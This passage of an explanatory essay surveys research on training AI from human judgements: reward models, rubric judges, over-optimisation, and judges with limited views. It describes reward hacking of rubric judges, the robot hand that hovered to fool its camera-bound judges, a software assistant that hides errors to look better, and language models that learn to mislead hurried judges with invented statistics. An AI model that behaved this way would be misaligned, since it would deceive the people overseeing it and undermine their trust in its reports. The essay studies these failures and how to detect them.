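Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would match training through a reward model if it could consider only the policies that are best for simple rewards, again assuming that the policies and reward models can represent the solutions exactly. They don't know how to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first. The hypothesis concerns which functions a network learns easily, not which ones it can represent, so their theorem on equal expressiveness still holds.

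A directly trained policy can be read as a reward, but that does not make its task as easy as judging. The probability it gives the next token reflects everything that could follow, so it already includes the results of planning ahead. A reward model only has to assess the finished summary.

#### Removing the gap

A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was no better. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, since it suggests that judging these summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

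The researchers also designed two tasks in which judging should be about as complex as producing, so the reward model should lose its advantage. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length. Two words need hardly any planning, so knowing which summaries are good is almost enough to write one. The reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

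In the second, a version of ROUGE scored each summary by counting the words it shared, in order, with a reference summary. A perfect reward model would need to contain the reference summary for every post, and anyone who had those summaries could produce the ideal one by copying it. The reward model brought no improvement. Another pass of direct training improved the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

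These results fit the hypothesis well, but both tasks changed more than the gap between judging and producing. A two-word summary leaves less room for any method to improve, and a reward model is bound to be poor at predicting overlap with a reference it has never seen. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited comparisons. The advantage stayed about the same as they added data, which they take to mean that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had.

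The same reasoning plausibly applies to the backflip, since OpenAI's formula for it is much simpler than a policy that performs one. But Hejna and colleagues' direct method beat a method with a reward model in some robot-arm tests, so using a reward model is not always better. Both methods learned from fixed recordings, so the reward model had no new attempts to score.

#### Learning to check without learning to produce

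Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, rule out the more obvious explanation for why directly trained models judge less accurately, which is that the same model must also learn the harder job of producing the behaviour.

When such a policy serves as a judge, its reward for an answer is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

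where π_ref is the model before training. Only the change in probability matters. If training triples the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to three in a billion and leaves wrong answers alone, the correct answer gets a reward of β ln 3, or 1.1β, and the wrong ones get about 0. The model now recognises the correct answer but will almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, using a language model with a billion parameters. Each prompt described a network, and the model learned from pairs of routes in which only one was a valid cycle. On new networks, an ordinary reward model ranked the valid route higher 98.0 per cent of the time. The directly trained model did so 99.3 per cent of the time, but it wrote no valid cycles itself.

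They attribute these models' weakness as judges to a reliance on exact wording. Ordinary reward models did better when someone had paraphrased or translated the answers, but the directly trained ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, and both explanations may be partly right. The cycle experiment also clearly demonstrates that a network can learn to check something it cannot produce.

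### Models that write better than they judge

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, and the gap in difficulty between judging and producing may not be the same for them. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two versions of the same tasks. In one, the model wrote a response, such as the next line of a dialogue, and people judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to choose the correct response from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing responses but worse than people at choosing them.

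The difference grew when the wrong options were subtler. In a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly 100 per cent of the time when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19 per cent when they contained subtle errors. People remained accurate on both. The models also made mistakes about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

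These findings compare models with people, so they don't show that models find judging harder than producing. In the image tests, models were more accurate at choosing than at producing. West and colleagues accept the usual view that, in people, understanding comes before expert production. Their results therefore support using people as judges, if anything, and are a reason not to assume that a model can judge well because it writes well. The scores are from 2023 models.

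Factual questions may be another exception. *The Future of Facts* cites an evaluation that found no gap between judging and producing answers when the model Qwen-2 answered general-knowledge questions. It attributes this to how well covered those facts were, rather than to a general absence of the gap. A model that has already learned an answer can both give it and recognise it.

### Fridges, yellow connectors and outsourced code

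In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues more broadly against the idea that judging is easier than producing. He disagrees with Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on the backflip, about whether people can safely delegate research to AI systems. Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or fridge, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. He did not notice them in the shop because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them.

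In the discussion below the post, he adds cases in which checking seems close to impossible:

- He cannot write down a test for whether a fridge is the best one for him, because he does not fully understand his own long-term values.
- If a hundred workers build a product and it fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector may never find out whether that part was at fault.
- A buyer of outsourced code could specify exactly what it should do and check it formally, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

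The last case also applies to one of Wei's examples. Wei says a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it works properly. A visitor can check that the pages load, but not that the site is secure.

One reply is that these cases show that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than making. Wentworth may be unable to tell which fridge is best, but he would find it much harder to build a better one. Someone choosing between judging and demonstrating only needs judging to be easier. One commenter also reports the opposite experience with popular products, whose hidden features mostly turn out to be clever ideas.

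But this reply settles the matter only if the easier judgement is also good enough. A buyer who can't see a fridge's flaws won't avoid them by choosing among a hundred fridges. An agent trained on the buyer's choices would learn to make fridges that look good in a shop.

Another commenter explains why checking code can be harder than writing it. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to understand whatever someone else has written. The reviewer can send back anything they can't follow, much as Christiano and colleagues' contractors could answer "can't tell", but that doesn't help when the code looks correct and contains a mistake.

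Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the backflip paper, suggests a way to make such checks easier in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large program, but if a second language model points out a possible bug, a person can much more easily tell whether it is real. This helps only with flaws that somebody finds, so a reviewer who has confirmed ten bugs still does not know whether there are more.

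Flaws that appear only after long use are hard for both the designer and the judge to detect. If a chair starts to hurt people's backs after six months, a buyer can't discover that in the shop, and the designer can't know it without a long trial. The problem is worse for a learner that needs hundreds of comparisons, because nobody can wait six months for each one. In practice, people will judge the chair by how it feels after a minute, and the learner will optimise for that.

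### Rubrics

For many goals in text, such as useful medical advice, no program can check the answer and expert comparisons are expensive. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly trained language models on rubrics, which are lists of written criteria with a number of points for each. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) and *ExecRubrics* (2026) set out the method formally. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response y to a question x meets each criterion k, giving $s_k(x,y)$ a value of 1 or 0. The reward is the share of the points earned:

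$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion k. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 2 for asking the child's age and 1 for avoiding jargon. A response that meets only the first and last criteria earns 6/8, or 0.75. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case of a single criterion that a program can check. Experts' rubrics are usually much longer, averaging between 7 and 31 criteria on four benchmarks examined in *Rubricon* (2026).

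Using a rubric partly means writing the goal down again. As with a hand-written reward, somebody has to decide in advance what matters and how much, and whatever they leave out earns nothing. But each criterion in a rubric can be a sentence that a competent reader would understand, such as "explains the risk clearly". *ExecRubrics* points out that a computer cannot evaluate such a sentence directly, so the method needs a judge to decide whether each criterion is met.

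#### Written criteria against overall impressions

*JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether experts judge better with a rubric or by comparing answers. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes the experiment. Practising attorneys graded answers that had been written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Their comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did so. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared answers than when it used the rubric.

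This is direct evidence that experts can recognise quality that a list of criteria misses. But *SoK* notes that the researchers produced the three levels by prompting a model, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers often have different strengths, and a rubric is more useful then because it shows which issues each answer covers. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers beforehand, so better rubrics might have narrowed the difference.

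A judge with a rubric can also miss errors that an expert would consider fatal. *SoK* describes a Polish study based on an examination for a public-procurement appeals board. A model judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had given the same answers 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

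#### Who writes the rubric

Writing a good rubric is hard for both people and language models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for research questions in pairwise matches. Rubrics from its automated method won 70 per cent of their matches, those a language model wrote from its own knowledge won 40 per cent, and those people wrote won 28 per cent. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of model-written rubrics under which poor responses get full marks.

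One remedy is to revise the criteria when training shows what they miss. *RARE* (2026) does this for models that write video scripts. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the model trained with revised rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed rubrics in 13, and the rest were ties or unresolved. The test was small, but it suggests that people, or models, write better criteria after seeing some attempts. *Open Rubric System* (2026) goes further and adapts the criteria to each pair of responses under a general set of rules, which makes judging with rubrics more like ordinary comparison.

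#### When the judge is also a model

Training on a rubric also means training on the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, B is the judge's bias, for example towards long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. The paper defines reward hacking as training that increases the average of B instead of the real quality. If a judge's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during training, the response may have improved by 0.2, or it may have become longer and no better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models learned to add lengthy evaluations of their own answers to persuade the judge that they had met the criteria.

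*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect this. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from a different family grades the same responses as the judge used in training. If one judge always scores a little higher, the difference between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's do not, the policy is probably learning to score well with the training judge without improving. The paper notes that the stronger judge can also be wrong, and a bias that both models share would not show up in the difference.

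## What goes wrong when the judge cannot see or assess what matters?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the judges approved because this looked like a grasp on video.

The robot could learn this without any intention to deceive. Suppose early in training the hand sometimes closes around a ball and sometimes stops in front of it. The judges prefer both to clips where the hand is far away, so the reward model learns to give both a high reward. Stopping in front of a ball takes much less precision than gripping it, so the robot is likely to learn that first by trial and error, and gripping then earns nothing extra. Even a reward model that receives the exact positions of hand and ball is not trained to separate the two, because the judges' answers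 do not distinguish them.

More answers of the same kind would only have strengthened the mistake, so the researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to make depth easy to estimate. This solved the problem because the judges knew what a grasp was and just couldn't see how far away things were. But somebody first had to notice that the grasps were not real, which is hard to see in the clips that fooled the judges.

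A better picture would not let the judge see torque, the turning force of a motor, so Christiano and colleagues left the usual torque penalties out of their hidden rewards. As a result, nobody was teaching the robots to move efficiently. A robot trained this way may drive its joints as hard as the simulator allows, provided the movement looks right. This is harmless in simulation, but it would waste energy and wear out the gears on a physical robot. A program can measure torque exactly, so the obvious remedy is to have one subtract a torque penalty from the learned reward.

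### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe judges with a partial view mathematically. Let s be everything that happens in a run and O(s) the part that the judge sees. Several different runs may look the same, so the judge gives each possible run s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). To the judge, the run is worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

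where G is the true return. If the judge thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the hand is holding the ball, and a grasp is worth 10 and a miss 0, then the grasp and the miss both look worth 9.

The judge compares runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of G. A learner that assumes the judge sees everything will therefore learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ and train the policy that looks best to the judge.

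Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that installs software. It has installed some drivers, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a failure then subtracts 6 points because users dislike hidden errors. The judge reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant either stopped there or tried the second package, failed and hid the error.

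The table gives the value of each choice in two situations. In the first, the installation works half the time, and a judge who sees the short log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it works one time in ten, and the judge puts that chance at 90 per cent.

| After installing the drivers | First situation: true value | First situation: value to the judge | Second situation: true value | Second situation: value to the judge |
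|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the package and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the package and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the judge values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An assistant that hides errors produces a visible success worth 11 half the time and the short log otherwise, so the judge sees an average value of 4.5. Its failures are actually worth −5, so the true average is 3. Logging errors would be better, but training on the judge's answers favours hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the judge rates the policy above the best one and overestimates its value by more.

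In the second situation, the assistant should stop, but a suspicious judge thinks a short log probably hides something. The assistant therefore looks best if it attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail and logs the failure, because the judge can then see that nothing was hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the policy gives up real value so that the judge underestimates it less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

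A more suspicious judge helps only in the first situation, where hiding errors no longer makes the assistant look better once the suspicion exceeds five sixths. In the second, stopping never looks best to the judge, because the assistant hides its errors when suspicion is lower and wastes effort showing its work when suspicion is higher. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each run can give the judge only one view, a policy that looks best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation and similar methods, because they learn from the same answers.

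### Working out what the judge believed

A learner that knew what the judge believed could interpret the judge's answers correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. If the judge approved of a clip because they thought the hand was holding the ball, the learner should conclude that holding the ball is good, even if the hand was not holding it.

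Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the software problem, with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. The ordinary learner failed on all four. The learner that took the judge's beliefs into account found the best policy on three, although the researchers attributed one of these results to luck. More answers would not have helped with the fourth, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The learner can infer only an average of the values of these two kinds of success from the judge's answers. A reward that greatly favours success with suppressed errors can therefore fit every answer perfectly.

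Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré find it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole runs, so they model beliefs about features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. They prove that a belief model can be good enough without being exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks. The proposal is theoretical, and drawing lines in the scene was a much simpler way to correct the judges of the robot hand. Modelling beliefs is more attractive when the judge can't be shown what they are missing, as with a proof they can't follow.

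### Judges who run out of time

A judge can have all the evidence and still lack the time or skill to assess it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on feedback makes such judges more likely to accept wrong answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program. The researchers first trained each model on examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward meant to resemble human approval. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments in this task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots. For the programming task,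 they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They evaluated outputs from before and after reinforcement learning for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

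| Task and training reward | Judges' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both times. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

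The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazy. The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and supported its choice with invented statistics that one judge found convincing. The programs became more tangled, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code, and some faulty programs passed every test a judge wrote.

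#### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the question-answering models had little chance of learning to be right. The training program cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could not check the answers. When the policy could not find the answer either, it could improve only by sounding more convincing.

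Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, and used a newer language model that could read longer texts and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they used the newer model but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

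They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. The cuts were milder in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products optimised for user feedback.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many developers also cut off long texts.

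The human study is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept polished wrong answers more readily than clumsy ones. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such answers, because most developers would try to give the model the text it is asked about. The new experiment also supports the lesson of the robot hand. A reward model without the passage is much like a judge who cannot see depth, and correct answers earned more reward once the passage was restored. But the policy got the passage back at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from giving it to the reward model.

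### Help with checking

When a judge is short of time or skill, a second language model can point out possible errors, as Leike suggests, or it can write tests, break the task into smaller parts or argue the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had tried all of these by 2024 but had mostly not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, with the exception of a 2022 study of model-written critiques by Saunders and others. Evidence that critiques help people catch ordinary mistakes is encouraging, but the mistakes that survive training on human approval are the ones that judges tended to miss.

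A critic trained on people's approval could also learn to write criticisms that merely sound right. Criticisms are safest when the judge can easily check them, for example by running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it.

Wen and colleagues tested one automatic aid, a probe that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether its output is bad. This kind of probe scored 99.3 per cent on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing would score 50. It did no better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment. A probe that detects deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that nobody intended.

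### A reward model that misjudges the judge

The robot hand's reward model correctly predicted what its judges would say, but the judges were mistaken. A reward model can also be wrong about what a competent judge would say, because it was trained on judgements of only a limited range of behaviour. Researchers can distinguish the two faults by showing the judge the policy's latest behaviour. If the judge dislikes something the reward model rates highly, the reward model is at fault, and training it on the new judgement will help to correct it. If the judge likes the behaviour too, either it is good or the judge is missing something, and researchers can't find out which by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

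In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured how this second fault develops. Human answers would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model made the comparisons, a second reward model learned from them, and a policy was trained on the second model's scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which raising the predicted reward further makes the behaviour worse.

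For reinforcement learning, the true score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Setting the slope, α − β ln d − β, to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score is back where it started at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and the whole gain is gone by the time d reaches 12.2. The predicted reward alone does not show when the policy has passed the peak.

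Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which makes the true score predictable. Larger policies performed better overall but gained less from the training, and they over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. In their experiment, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, raised the predicted reward at a given distance from that policy but did not measurably raise the true score.

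Over-optimisation also happens without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true score and found that the same curve describes methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Smaller models were especially likely to rely on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

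It would help to know in advance how far training can go with a given set of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later research has often taken the reward model as given.

#### More feedback as training proceeds

The usual remedy is to keep asking the judge for comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues used only early comparisons, the result was the endless rallies in *Pong*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well repeated feedback works for language models. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a judge chose the better answer to each. A new reward model was trained on those choices, and the policy was then trained on the new model's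 scores. The judge was itself a reward model with 7 billion parameters, many times larger than the ones trained on its choices.

Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was also safer, although this discards what it has learned. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

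This is good evidence that continued feedback corrects a reward model, but the simulated judge was right by definition, so the experiment can't show what continued feedback does when the judge has a blind spot. With the robot hand, the judge would have kept approving of hovering in every round.

#### Acting on uncertainty

Another remedy is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose three models give one behaviour scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all three give another 0.5. The first behaviour has the higher average, 0.6, but a cautious learner that goes by the lowest score will choose the second. Wolf and colleagues call this cautious approach promising, and note that simple averaging brought only limited improvements in earlier work. In their own experiments, keeping all the old comparisons mattered more than how they combined the reward models.

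Merk and colleagues did the opposite, giving their drone a bonus for behaviour on which its reward models disagreed. Such behaviour is worth trying while a judge is still giving feedback, because the judge can say whether it is good. Once the feedback stops, avoiding it is safer.

Neither approach helps when the judge is mistaken. Reward models trained on feedback from the same judges would all confidently score the hovering hand as if it had grasped the ball.

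### Judges who disagree or change their minds

People often judge the same output differently. Collecting more opinions helps if their mistakes are independent. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time. But a majority vote doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistakes, so high agreement is a poor guarantee that they are right. Wen and colleagues found signs of shared errors in their programming task, where different people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

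Judges may also want different things. If half prefer a fast walk and half a calm one, the pooled answers split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives both walks the same reward, as it would if no judge had a preference. Collecting more answers won't help unless each is recorded with the judge who gave it, so that the learner can fit a separate reward for each judge or group. If the judges disagree only because they understood the task differently, clearer instructions can help, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues' labellers.

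A single judge can be inconsistent too. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described judges whose criteria change as they see more outputs. Someone teaching the Hopper to flip might at first favour whichever clip shows more rotation. After watching fifty crashes, they may decide that one clean turn is better than a turn and a half that lands the robot on its head. This change isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may learn what they want by seeing what is possible.

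For the learner, however, the early answers now contradict the later ones. Wolf and colleagues' best method keeps every comparison, so it would preserve the contradiction, and their simulated judge used the same criterion throughout. A sensible precaution is to show the judge some old pairs again from time to time. If the judge now answers differently, the old answers should count for less. Comparisons that the new criterion doesn't reverse, such as preferring a clean flip to a twitch, remain useful.

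### The same faults in formulas and demonstrations

A formula would have avoided the robot hand's mistake, because the simulator tracks the three-dimensional distance between the hand and the ball, and a program can check whether the ball rises with the hand. Hovering would then earn no reward. But a formula omits whatever its author did not think to measure, as with the humanoid that threw its package instead of pushing it. It can also fail in situations its author never imagined, much as a reward model fails outside its training data. A programmer can at least read the formula and add the missing term, whereas a judge's oversight is recorded only as a few hundred wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

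Demonstrators often notice errors that judges miss. A person steering the hand with the same misleading camera might also misjudge the depth, but they would notice when the fingers closed on nothing and the ball stayed where it was. A policy that copies their actions is not rewarded for looking good. It does inherit their clumsiness and limited skill, and people differ in how they perform a task just as they do in how they judge it. If the learner infers a reward from the demonstrations and maximises it, over-optimisation becomes possible again, because the agent can reach situations that no demonstrator entered.

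When a system is trained on people's judgements, watching the result may not reveal the fault, a danger that the other methods largely avoid. Anyone who watched the boat in *CoastRunners* could tell that it wasn't racing, whereas the robot hand's mistake got into the reward through the judgements of people who were watching it. Wen and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. People can reject an answer that exploits only the reward model, but an answer that misleads judges can also mislead the developers who check a few examples.

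The final test should therefore include evidence that the judges did not have, such as readings from a contact sensor in the robot's fingers or the assessment of a reader with unlimited time. The test should also not be used in training, because a policy trained to pass it may learn to exploit its flaws too.
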